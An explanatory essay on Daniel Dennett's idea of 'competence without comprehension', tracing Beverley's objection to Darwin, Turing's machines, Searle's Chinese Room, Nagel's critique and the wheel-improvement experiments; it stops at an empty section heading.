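# Dennett's "strange inversion of reasoning" and competence without comprehension

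## Where does the phrase come from, and what do Darwin and Turing have in common?

"Competence without comprehension" is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for the ability to do or make something reliably and well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. Dennett (1942–2024) thought that Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing had each discovered it, Darwin in the history of life and Turing in computation. He introduced both discoveries with the phrase "a strange inversion of reasoning", which came from a complaint by one of Darwin's Victorian opponents.

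Darwin inverted the old assumption that good design must come from a mind that already understands. John Locke argued for this assumption in 1690. He held that matter could no more produce thought than nothingness could produce matter, so a thinking being must have existed from eternity. In *Evolution as Algorithm*, Dennett (1995) quoted Locke at length to illustrate the position that Darwin destroyed. About a century after Locke, the clergyman William Paley compared living things to a watch, whose well-fitted parts point to a watchmaker. According to *Teleonomy*, a paper on the language of purpose in biology, Paley held that only an intelligent creator could produce such an appearance of purpose.

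### Beverley's refutation

Robert Mackenzie Beverley, who died in 1868, was a Yorkshireman with a Cambridge law degree and a long record of quarrels. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* entry describes a "poet and controversialist" who attacked the church, Cambridge and, anonymously, Darwin. In his anonymous book, *The Darwinian Theory of the Transmutation of Species*, Beverley set out to examine the theory Darwin had published in 1859 and refute all of it. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue dates the 386-page book to 1867 and lists its author as "a graduate of the University of Cambridge".

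Darwin admitted that "natural selection" and "struggle for existence" were metaphors, and Beverley replied that a theory resting on two metaphors rests on nothing. But Beverley's book is remembered for a different objection. Beverley wrote that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and put its fundamental principle in capitals, that one need not know how to make "a perfect and beautiful machine" in order to make it. Beverley accused Darwin of "a strange inversion of reasoning" that credited Absolute Ignorance with the creative work of Absolute Wisdom.

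Beverley meant this as a refutation. He stated the principle baldly so that readers would see it as absurd, an argument that needs no biological evidence. It works only on readers who already believe that fine machines come only from makers who know their trade, as many did in the 1860s. *Mr. Darwin's Recent Inductions*, an 1868 article in the Eclectic Review, praised Beverley's book as an "overwhelming" refutation and repeated the line about the machine almost word for word. The reviewer's own example was the honeycomb, and he borrowed the philosopher Thomas Reid's remark that when a bee builds geometrically, "the geometry is not in the bee, but in that Great Geometrician" who made everything.

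### Why the summary is accurate

Darwin had an account of the honeycomb too, and it shows how natural selection works. Bees differ in how they build, and they inherit some of the differences. They must consume honey to make wax, so a colony that happens to space its cells in a way that uses slightly less wax has more honey left over. It survives the winter more often and founds more new colonies, which inherit the habit. The habit becomes common. Then some colony varies again, and the same process starts from the improved level. Darwin supposed that comb-building began with rough, roundish cells and passed through something like the cells of the Mexican *Melipona* bee before arriving at the hexagons of the hive-bee. The Eclectic's reviewer counted five assumptions in Darwin's account of the last stage and found the whole thing comic.

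Nothing in this sequence knows geometry, neither the bees nor the process that sorts them, in which some colonies starve and others don't. So Beverley's sentence is right that the theory requires the maker to have no knowledge, and Dennett's comment in 1995 was "Exactly!"

The summary does leave something out. Ignorance alone makes nothing, however long it has. The Eclectic's reviewer thought Darwin's argument was that ignorance and helplessness, given "time enough", could accomplish anything, and if that were the theory it would deserve the mockery. Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, borrowed a calculation from the writer William Poundstone about a monkey typing *Hamlet* by accident: the chance is one in fifty, multiplied by itself 150,000 times. No amount of available time helps much against a number like that. What helps is keeping the partial successes, so that each new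 accident starts from the best of the earlier ones instead of from a blank page. Darwin called this preservation, and it does the work that Beverley thought only wisdom could do. (The word "perfect" is also too strong. Organs are well tuned to their owners' needs, with flaws.)

### Turing's machine

When Turing published his paper on computable numbers in 1936, a computer was a person. Offices employed thousands of them to calculate tables for navigation, gunnery and engineering. Many were women, many had mathematics degrees, and they understood arithmetic. In his 2012 Atlantic essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, Dennett described how Turing took these clerks as a model and asked how much of their understanding the job needed.

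Turing analysed computation by describing a clerk who looks at a few symbols, acts on them according to the stage the work has reached, and goes on to the next stage. He limited how many symbols the clerk could take in at one glance. If a step required judgement, such as telling apart two long rows of nines that differ by one digit, he split it into smaller steps, like comparing one digit at a time, until no step needed judgement. The result is a table of rules. Modern textbooks describe the Turing machine as a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

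A very small machine can add one to a number in binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 and gives the places, from the right, the values one, two, four, eight and so on. The head starts on the rightmost digit. The machine has one working state and three rules:

- If the square holds 1, write 0 and move one square left.
- If the square holds 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

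Here is the machine at work on 1011, the binary for eleven.

| Step | Tape before the step | Symbol under the head | Action | Tape after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 1 (first from the right) | write 0, move left | 1010 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1 (second from the right) | write 0, move left | 1000 |
| 3 | 1000 | 0 (third from the right) | write 1, stop | 1100 |

The result, 1100, is twelve. The rule for blanks matters when every digit is a 1. The machine turns 111 into 000, moves past the left end to a blank and writes a 1 there, giving 1000, which is eight. The procedure works for a number of any length, yet the rules contain no reference to numbers, adding or carrying. If the digits were replaced with circles and crosses, a person who had never seen binary could follow the rules and repeatedly add one correctly without knowing it.

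Blaise Pascal had built an adding machine in 1642, but Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine could do the work of any other Turing machine. When the other machine's rule table is written on the tape in a suitable code, this universal machine looks up each rule and follows it. Almost all mathematicians also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that such machines can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step by rote. Nobody can prove it, because the notion of a procedure one can follow by rote is informal.

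### An ignorant maker and an ignorant machine

Dennett connected the two ideas in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, a 2009 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. He quoted Beverley's capitalised sentence about the maker, that "it is not requisite to know how to make it", and then wrote a matching sentence for Turing, also in capitals: to be "a perfect and beautiful computing machine", "it is not requisite to know what ..."

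The two sentences are similar, but Beverley's says that the maker of a machine can be ignorant, while Dennett's says that the machine itself can be. Either can be true without the other. The adder above is ignorant, but whoever wrote its three rules knew exactly what they were for. In Darwin's account, the hive-bee is ignorant of geometry, and so is the natural selection that produced it. Natural selection also produced Turing, who understood arithmetic very well.

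Reid's remark about the bee shows why the difference matters. Reid accepted that the bee knew no geometry, as long as its maker did. A Victorian theologian could likewise have accepted a machine that adds without understanding arithmetic, so Turing's discovery does not by itself threaten the old view that mind comes first. It threatens a different belief, that a skill like calculation requires understanding in whoever or whatever exercises it.

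### The objection that somebody wrote the program

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show the work of an intelligent cause), made a version of this point six days after Dennett's Atlantic essay appeared. In *Dennett on Competence without Comprehension*, Dembski (2012) argued that a Turing machine does nothing until it has a program, and that people invariably write the programs. The universal machine makes this plainer, since its own set of rules can be tiny because all the cleverness is in the instructions that somebody loads onto the tape. On this reading, Turing's work supports the theory Dennett wanted to discredit, in which intelligence passes down from a designer to the thing designed.

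Dembski is right about the machines of 1936. Dennett had already raised the problem in the essay itself, asking whether the genius of Turing and later programmers puts Turing "in the God role". He gave one answer there, and his earlier writing implies another.

The essay's answer is that machines can learn. Turing discussed this in 1950 and noticed an apparent paradox. If fixed rules describe everything a machine will ever do, how can its rules change? His solution was that some basic rules stay fixed and govern how other, temporary rules are revised, much as the United States Constitution stays in force while legislation changes. Such a machine can acquire abilities that its designer never wrote into it and may not have. This weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it, since somebody still had to design the learning procedure.

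The stronger answer is that the programmers' own origin needs explaining. In the 2001 address Dennett contrasted two pictures of creation. In the top-down picture, only something grand and clever can make something lesser, as a potter makes a pot and never the reverse. In the bottom-up picture, simple processes with no foresight accumulate design until some of their products are clever enough to design things themselves. The second picture still includes top-down design, such as Turing's work at his desk, but such design arrived late, and the designer has to be explained too. Poundstone makes the same point about *Hamlet*. Crediting the play to Shakespeare is correct, but it leaves open where the design in Shakespeare came from. Dennett called a product of evolution that speeds up further design, such as a programmer, a "crane", and opposed it to a "skyhook", a designing power with no such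 history behind it.

This reply works, but it depends entirely on Darwin's theory. It will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Dembski does, that natural selection could not have produced a Turing. He argues that evolution achieves nothing of consequence unless something has first "programmed" it with a suitable fitness landscape, meaning the pattern that fixes which variants do better than others. For the bees, though, that landscape is little more than how much energy they need to make wax and how long the winter lasts, and it is hard to see how either was programmed. One can still fairly ask why the world has laws that let small improvements add up to anything significant, but that is a very old question and is no longer about computers.

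### How Dennett's wording changed

Dennett used Beverley's passage for more than twenty years and repeatedly misidentified its author. In 1995 he credited it to an anonymous review in the Athenaeum, a London weekly, of 8 February 1867. The year is probably a slip for 1868, since the magazine came out on Saturdays and 8 February was a Saturday in 1868 but not in 1867. The page he cited carries a review of Beverley's book, so he most likely found the passage quoted there and took it for the reviewer's own words. That would also explain why the 2009 paper dates it to 1868. By 2001 he was calling the critic "MacKenzie", and in the Atlantic essay he called him "Robert Beverly MacKenzie", swapping the middle name and surname.

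Dennett linked Darwin to computing in stages. The short 1995 text calls evolution an algorithm, a mechanical step-by-step procedure, but does not mention Turing. Dennett's book of the same year, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, refers to hostility to artificial intelligence and "its evil twin, Darwinism", as quoted in Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*. The 2001 address compares Beverley's scorn with the later scorn for believers in what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI", the view that people can build a machine with real intelligence. By 2009, Dennett was crediting Turing with an inversion too. He later credited one to David Hume, and his *Publications* page at Tufts University lists a 2023 piece on "Haig's 'strange inversion of reasoning'", named after the biologist David Haig.

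The phrase "competence without comprehension" was in print by 2009 at the latest, when Dennett used it in answering critics who hold that a creature either has a full-blown mind or has none. He replied that Turing's insight has supplied many devices that seem to understand in part. We may insist on calling what they have competence without comprehension, he wrote, but the more competent they become, the less persuasive it is to say that they comprehend nothing. The phrase was then a label that a sceptic might insist on, but three years later, in The Atlantic, Dennett used it to name what Darwin and Turing had both discovered. Much of his long book about the evolution of minds, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), relied on the idea. The New York Review of Books summed up Darwin's contribution, as the book presents it, as a way to resist explaining all competence and design by intelligence.

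The change of role has caused some confusion because the slogan can sound like a claim that comprehension is unreal or permanently absent, and Dennett meant neither. In a talk for Big Think, he said that people send their children to university to acquire comprehension, expecting competence to follow. He said Darwin and Turing had shown that this is backwards, and that comprehension is an effect of many competences working together.

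## How does Dennett get comprehension out of competence?

Dennett's account starts well below comprehension, with what he calls free-floating rationales. A free-floating rationale is a reason why a trait or behaviour is good that no mind has represented, at least until a biologist works it out. For example, the larva of the caddis fly catches its food from the water with a sieve. In his 2009 paper, Dennett set a picture of such a sieve beside a diagram of a lobster trap, which has similar features for similar reasons. The trap's makers knew their reasons and described them in a patent application. Nobody knew the reasons for the sieve, which are not represented in the larva's brain or in natural selection, since natural selection is only some larvae eating better than others and leaving more young.

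A cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest and pushes the host's eggs out, which leaves more food for itself. This extra food is why the behaviour exists, but the chick, as Dennett put it, "has no Need to Know". People have free-floating rationales too. *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (Dennett, 2018), his summary of the 2017 book, gives the human example of disgust, which typically has good reasons that researchers are only now discovering.

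Dennett may seem to be using "reason" in two senses. In *Mental Evolution*, a review of the same book, Rathkopf (2017) raised the worry that a person's reasons are principles the person thinks with, while the larva doesn't think with any such principles. Dennett's defence is that a reason can exist before anyone represents it. Rathkopf found this more a recommendation about how to talk than the conclusion of an argument. That seems right, but it matters little, since Dennett can drop the word and say that sieves of this shape became common because they catch more food. This was true before there were biologists, a biologist can discover it, and it is all Dennett needs for the next step.

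### Understanding by degrees

Rathkopf glosses Dennett's "comprehension" as a grasp of the principles behind a thing, such as people can have. Dennett thought it came in degrees, with "no principled line" above which true comprehension begins. Big Think's *Darwin & Turing* (2012) quotes his examples of a small child who "sorta" understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor" and of Dennett himself, who "sorta" understood E=mc². The child knows which man she means and perhaps that doctors see sick people, but she couldn't say whether a doctor of philosophy counts. She understands part of what an adult understands, and the adult's understanding also has gaps.

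On this view, researchers should ask how much an animal understands, and one way to find out is to change its circumstances. Rathkopf cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who showed that almost anything roughly the size and shape of a mother bird's beak triggers her chicks' seemingly clever begging for food. Dennett's rule for such cases is to credit an animal with comprehension only when competence alone cannot account for what it does. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, compared this to the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule for explaining animal behaviour. Dennett's rule leaves room for partial understanding, because he wanted researchers to assume only that human-level comprehension was absent until shown otherwise. Tufts Now, describing the book in 2017, gave the chimpanzee that fishes for ants with a twig as a case where competence had produced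 some degree of comprehension.

### Four grades of creature

Dennett sorted minds into four grades, which he called the Tower of Generate and Test. At every grade, one process produces variants and another removes the bad ones. The grades differ in where this removal happens.

- A Darwinian creature is born with its habits. Those that like the berry die, those that happen to dislike it breed, and no individual learns anything.
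- A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error. It eats the berry, falls ill and eats fewer next time, if it survives.
- A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, has an internal model of its surroundings and tries the action out there first, so that a bad idea can die in the animal's place.
- A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, has a whole kit of models and thinking tools, and can also think about the models themselves. If a neighbour warns it about the berry, it can ask how the neighbour knows.

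Only people are fully Gregorian. Comprehension comes late in this scheme, since even a Popperian creature can use its model without understanding it. Clatterbuck saw a difficulty in explaining what selects one action over another while the animal is only rehearsing them, because the world isn't testing them and there is no little judge inside the animal's head.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admitted that he had skimped on the transitions between grades and that the four creatures were "cartoons or caricatures". He then sketched how feelings could select among options. Each option arouses a faint attraction or aversion before the animal acts, and the animal rejects those that repel it. His intermediate case was a rat that learns to avoid a particular smell after a single bad experience (the Garcia effect). The rat acts as though it had thought ahead, but an experimenter can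 easily trick it because it relies only on the smell. Dennett saw the same reaction in scholars who recoil from any hypothesis that "smacks of teleology" before they have examined it. The sketch explains how a choice can happen without a judge, but it leaves a large gap between avoiding a smell and having a model in which to rehearse a plan. Dennett did not present it as a tested theory.

### From the termite mound to the Sagrada Família

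Australian cathedral termites build elaborate mounds that regulate the temperature and gases of the colony underground. No termite knows this, and Tufts Now quotes Dennett's remark that there is "no architect termite". Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, resembles one of these mounds. There are reasons for both shapes, but Gaudí could represent his reasons, reflect on them and improve them.

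Dennett thought genes alone could not explain the difference, and he credited culture, above all words. He argued that words spread almost unnoticed, much as viruses do, and that clever people did not invent them, nor did people adopt them because they saw their use. He used the biologist Richard Dawkins's term "memes" for words and other ways of acting that spread by copying.

Clatterbuck uses "hammer" to illustrate how a word could help someone who barely understands it. A person repeatedly hears "hammer" when an object of a certain shape is present and someone is joining wood, and the word makes the shape and the use stand out. Saying "hammer" to a carpenter then gets the wood joined better than the speaker could have managed or even imagined. The speaker benefits from the carpenter's knowledge without needing to have it. Dennett had noted in 2009 that language can also carry information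 through a chain of people who merely parrot it.

Dennett thinks comprehension grows out of this practice, both in each child and in the history of the species. Speakers use words and later notice that they are using them. They also adjust their meanings to match other people's, mostly without realizing it. Talking to others gives them the means to talk to themselves, so they can ask what they are doing and why. Someone who answers correctly has grasped a rationale that was previously free-floating.

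People can then use the tools they have to make better ones. Dennett's example is the straightedge. A toolmaker needs a straightedge to make a straightedge, but the first one was crude and each generation improved on the last, so there is no infinite regress. By the 1960s the remaining errors were so small that a diagram had to magnify them a million times. People could likewise begin to acquire comprehension without already having it in full.

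Clatterbuck doubted that words could have started the process, because they are useful only among creatures that already cooperate and can already track the relations that the words pick out. If tracking those relations takes comprehension, then words did not create comprehension. Dennett replied that cooperation and shared attention could have evolved together with language, out of the primitive imitation found in many species. He suggested that "maybe" the social structure of our ancestors had something to do with why only humans went on to develop language. This is the weakest part of the account, because it describes a route that evolution could have taken, with little evidence that it did. Dennett told Tufts Now that the order of events was still wide open.

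### The argument from uncomprehending parts

Gaudí's brain was itself something like a termite colony, with billions of neurons and no architect neuron. If understanding can never come from things that do not understand, Dennett's story fails at this point, however much culture he adds. His 2009 paper contains a short argument that it can. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. The other competences of life come from parts that are not alive and understand nothing, such as the proteins that move loads around a cell or proofread its DNA.
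2. Comprehension is a competence too.
3. Nobody has given a good reason to treat it as an exception.
4. So comprehension, too, probably comes from parts that understand nothing.

Dennett put his conclusion as a question: "why should comprehension itself be the lone exception?" This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who finds it obvious that uncomprehending parts cannot add up to comprehension. They have to explain why lifeless parts can add up to a living cell. In his summary of the book, Dennett also compares comprehension to colour, since a thing can be red although none of its atoms has any colour.

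Dennett wrote that uncomprehending competences can deliver comprehension "given the right organization". The difficulty is that his argument gives no way to tell which organisations are right. A stomach, like a brain, is made of molecules that understand nothing, and the stomach as a whole understands nothing either. The four grades are his attempt to describe the right organisation, but he said they are more like specifications, which only hint at how anything could meet them.

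The argument also limits how widely the slogan "competence without comprehension" applies. If comprehension is made of competences, then enough of them, properly organised, are comprehension. Dennett accepted this when he called the denial of all comprehension "less and less persuasive". The slogan fits the cuckoo chick, but it fits less well as a creature's competences become more sophisticated.

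His rule about animals needs careful reading for the same reason. Taken strictly, it would imply that even Gaudí comprehended nothing, because on Dennett's own theory everything Gaudí did can be explained in terms of neurons, without mentioning comprehension. The rule makes sense only for explanations of the whole creature. A simple response to beak-shaped things explains why the chick begs, but nothing so simple would predict how Gaudí would redesign a column on learning that the stone was weak. On this reading, comprehension is a very broad and flexible competence that responds to reasons. John Searle thought that a machine could display all of that competence and still understand nothing.

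### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) targeted a program from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a person can tell that he didn't, and the program could answer such questions too.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the characters he hands back are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program understands nothing either, because he has everything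 the program could give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the wider target is functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, whatever it is made of.

Searle had an answer to the idea of "sorta" understanding. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all, and he put the computer's understanding at zero too. He was right that a scale of degrees can include zero, just as the lack of a sharp line between bald and hairy men doesn't mean that every bald man has some hair.

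The usual reply, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle found it hard to believe that anyone could think a person plus "bits of paper" might understand what the person alone did not. Dennett defended the systems reply and complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle was ridiculing it and, by his own admission, had trouble taking it seriously.

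A better complaint is that Searle moves from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in the man understands", which does not follow. A man's visual system calculates depth from tiny differences between the images in his two eyes, even though he may be unable to do that calculation himself. Searle's stronger point is that the only evidence for understanding in the memorised rules is the quality of the answers, and he and his critics disagree about whether good answers are enough.

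Searle's Chinese room argument rests on a claim about intentionality, the philosophical term for the property of being about something. Searle held that a computer's symbols are about hamburgers only in the minds of the people who program and use it, while a person's thoughts are about hamburgers without anyone having to interpret them. Dennett denied that people have this kind of original meaning. He argued that our thoughts get their meaning from the processes that shaped our brains, including natural selection, so a machine's meaning is no less real for coming from engineers. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman that Edelman's robot had intentionality as real as any on the planet, and wrote that it was artificial and "none the worse for that".

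In 2009 Dennett classed Searle among the "mind creationists", people who cannot accept Turing's inversion just as creationists cannot accept Darwin's. But the two men agreed on more than the label suggests. Searle thought that people are machines and that brains produce understanding by ordinary biological means, so he could accept that neurons which understand nothing can together produce understanding. He rejected the idea that running the right program is enough, whatever the machine is made of. He thought understanding also depends on causal powers that brains have, but he could not say which powers those are, so his account has a gap much like Dennett's.

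### Nagel on what is left out

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the 2017 book for The New York Review of Books, found much of this story "true and insightful". He disagreed with Dennett's treatment of consciousness, meaning what it is like to see a colour or taste chocolate. Consciousness in this sense is different from understanding, since a baby can feel pain while understanding almost nothing about it.

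Dennett called consciousness a "user-illusion" and compared it to a computer desktop, where a folder icon represents machinery that looks nothing like a folder. Nagel gave the counterexample of looking at the American flag. There seem to be red stripes in his visual field, but on Dennett's view, as Nagel understood it, those stripes are no more real than Santa Claus, and there is only a belief about stripes and activity in the brain. Nagel objected that every illusion is itself an experience, so nobody can be under the illusion of having experiences. Answering a letter from the bioengineer Roy Black, he added that he accepted that neural activity causes experience but doubted that experience is nothing more than neural activity, since a physical description leaves out how things are from the inside.

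Dennett answered an objection of this kind in 2018, when the philosopher Galen Strawson accused him of denying consciousness. "Of course, consciousness exists," he wrote in *‘Magic, Illusions, and Zombies’* in The New York Review of Books, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". He said the illusion is our conviction that we are directly acquainted with special inner properties. He argued that having experiences does not make someone an authority on what experience is, just as having cancer does not make a patient an authority on what cancer is. He compared explaining consciousness to explaining how a magician saws a lady in half, where one should try the dull explanations before proposing new physics. Strawson replied that a "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life, would count as conscious in Dennett's sense.

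Dennett's analogies show that people can be wrong about their own minds, but not that a complete account of what a brain does would leave nothing out. He described his naturalism here as a "pragmatic policy", a decision about which explanations to try first.

Dennett's account of how creatures came to grasp reasons, from the cuckoo to Gaudí, could be correct even if Nagel is right. Nagel's objection would undermine it only if nothing can understand without having experiences, and he does not argue for that in his review. Dennett himself linked comprehension to consciousness, writing in his summary that "with comprehension comes consciousness". The argument from uncomprehending parts cannot support that claim because it covers only competences, and Nagel's point is that having an experience is more than being able to do something.

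## How is the idea used as a thinking tool, and when does it mislead?

One can use Dennett's idea without first deciding what consciousness is. It also works as a thinking tool, meaning a word, method or comparison that makes some thoughts easier to have. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Take something that a person, an animal or a machine does well.
2. Ask whether anyone or anything has to grasp why it works.
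3. Look for a process that could produce it without that grasp, such as natural selection, copying or trial and error.
4. Work out what observation would tell the two cases apart, and go and make it.

Manioc is a root that can poison people unless the cook prepares it properly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's finding that cooks pass the method down the generations without understanding the causal reasons for its steps. Copying could account for this if families who leave out an important step fall ill and others stop imitating them. This explanation is the third step of the procedure. For the fourth, the same paper points out that copying works while the situation stays the same, but adapting a technique to a new situation often requires knowing why it worked. If water runs short and cooks have to shorten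 the recipe, those who know that its aim is to remove a poison can work out what to keep, unlike those who have only copied it.

The third step shows only that comprehension may be unnecessary. Someone who stops there has a possible explanation but no evidence that it is true.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Dennett also applied the phrase "strange inversion" to cases where he thought people mistake an effect for a cause. For example, he argued that honey tastes sweet to us because we evolved to like it, although it seems obvious that we like it because it is sweet. Sugar is a good source of energy, so those of our ancestors who liked it did better. A sugar molecule is sweet only in its effect on creatures like us.

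Dennett found a similar reversal in David Hume's account of causation. When one billiard ball hits another, we expect the second to move because we have seen this happen many times. When it does, we think we saw that it had to. On Dennett's reading of Hume, we mistake our own fulfilled expectation for a necessity in the balls.

Schliesser (2018), in *A Genealogy of Modernity and Dennett’s Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, pointed out that Dennett never defined the phrase and used it for two different patterns. In the cases of Darwin and Turing, something less intelligent explains something more intelligent, though people assume the reverse. In Hume's case, a habit of the mind explains people's feeling of necessity, though they assume that necessity in the world explains the regularities they see. Darwin removed a mind from the explanation while Hume added one, so the two patterns are almost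 opposites.

Schliesser traced both patterns to Spinoza, who complained in the *Ethics* that belief in purposes turns nature "completely upside down". Dennett, who had taught Schliesser as an undergraduate, accepted the correction. In Dennett (2018), *Comment on Schliesser*, he agreed that Hume's inversion has a different structure from the other two and called it "a second cousin, perhaps".

The difference affects whether anyone can carry out the fourth step. If Dennett is right about sweetness, animals whose ancestors had no use for sugar should generally not be drawn to it, and a researcher can check this. It is much harder to think of a way to check Hume's claim, because the billiard balls would move in the same way whether the necessity was in them or only in us. Schliesser notes that the philosopher Saul Kripke was suspicious of a similar device for reversing priorities, and that Kripke's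 examples included Hume on causation.

Some suspicion of these inversions is healthy, because anyone can turn a causal claim around. Schliesser suggested that historians look at how many scientific breakthroughs involved an inversion of this kind. They would also have to count the failed inversions, most of which are forgotten. In his reply, Dennett warned that a major inversion has to compete for attention with "all the crackpot theories", such as those about quantum consciousness and ancient alien visitors, so anyone who offers one "had better have some tempting results". Darwin had such results, including an explanation of the honeycomb, and the strangeness of his reasoning added nothing to the case for it.

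### Dennett's Canon

Dennett's rule about animals, which Clatterbuck named "Dennett's Canon", makes the third step of the procedure a default. In his 2017 book, Dennett tells readers "don't indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism" if competence alone explains what an animal does.

Clatterbuck notes that few if any single acts require sophisticated thinking, because a simple process can produce clever-looking behaviour given the right circumstances and experience. So a researcher who follows the Canon and sees an animal do something clever once will nearly always conclude that it didn't understand what it was doing.

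Clatterbuck's main criticism is that every rule of this kind depends on strong assumptions about which minds exist and how they evolved. Darwin thought the minds of people and animals differed only in degree, so he wanted to explain both by the same principles, and he ended up seeing sophisticated minds in many animals. Lloyd Morgan preferred the lower explanation because he thought minds came in three levels (instinct, intelligence and reason), each depending on the one below. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought it simplest to assume that chimpanzees who behave like us also think like us, since they are our close relatives. Simplicity can't settle this, because the simplest mechanism inside the chimpanzee may not give the simplest account of how chimpanzees and people came to behave alike.

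Dennett assumes that human comprehension grew out of words, so Clatterbuck's doubts about that account apply to the Canon too. If some comprehension came before words, animals without language may have it, and researchers ought to credit them with it.

Dennett admitted that de Waal's assumption was the simplest one and "deeply attractive", but thought it wise to set it aside. He argued that competence without comprehension is found everywhere in the living world, and that comprehension is "almost always optional". Because this argument relies on how common such competence is, it is good for an unfamiliar worm but much weaker for chimpanzees, which are far more closely related to us than most living things are.

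Dennett used a term from statistics, the "null hypothesis", for the absence of human-level comprehension. That is a reasonable place to start, but an experiment can fail to reject a null hypothesis because it was too crude to detect anything, and in that case we learn very little from the result.

Whether an animal comprehends what it is doing also depends on which reason is meant. Some antelopes leap high in the air when a predator chases them, which biologists call stotting. One suggested reason is that the leap shows how fit the antelope is, so that the predator goes after a slower animal. Dennett used this as an example of a reason that the animal itself does not have. In a 2020 review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Maung agreed that the antelope need not know anything about signalling, but thought it plausible that it acts because it understands that the predator is a threat. If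 so, "the antelope doesn't comprehend what it is doing" is only partly true. The second step of the procedure therefore needs to name the reason in question.

### The wheel experiment

People should be easier to test than antelopes because they can answer questions about what they understand. Maxime Derex and colleagues published such a test in 2019, which Scientific American described at the time in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights placed off-centre in the right direction give it a better start. The best wheel is a compromise between the two.

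Each student had five tries. Before starting, the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Over fourteen chains of five students, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved more than two thirds of the possible improvement.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was about 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. On this measure, the students' understanding hadn't improved, even though the wheels had become a good deal better.

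In another fourteen chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this made little difference to speed. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have taught them about it. Derex told Scientific American that they "get stuck with a partially correct solution."

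Derex also told the magazine that the students "had no clue about why it works", but the experiment doesn't show that. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, objected in the same article that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding and the students did not tinker at random. They avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects.

It is also hard to say how much understanding a score of 4.6 represents. For each pair, students could choose the first wheel, the second wheel or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. Someone guessing among all three answers would average 3.3 out of ten, while someone guessing only between the two wheels would average 5.

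François Osiurak's group in Lyon noticed the "no difference" answer option while working on a paper that took the opposite view. They suspected that students would expect it to be right about a third of the time and would lose marks by choosing it, as they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. They built a copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that understanding rose over the generations along with speed.

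A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues in Gothenburg, ran the experiment with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They used the original ten pairs but dropped the "no difference" answer, and they also marked each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to wheel speed, but the theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

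The marks for theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone after the first person in a chain could read the previous person's theory, and someone can pass on a good sentence about weights and axles without understanding it. Some of the improvement in the theories could therefore be copying, which the experimenters were trying to distinguish from understanding.

All three groups found that chains of people build faster wheels. They disagree about whether understanding grows along the way, and even if it does, it may result from handling better wheels rather than cause the improvement. Osiurak's group later compared blind copying with reasoning in another experiment, and the paper's title states their conclusion: *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, though.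 In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd readily accept that people reason about technology in complex ways, but they object that Osiurak and a colleague overlooked how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a group can improve a design further than its members' understanding would suggest. They do not show that the members understood nothing, because a student who avoids the worst arrangements from the start probably understands something.

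### The wasp and the cricket

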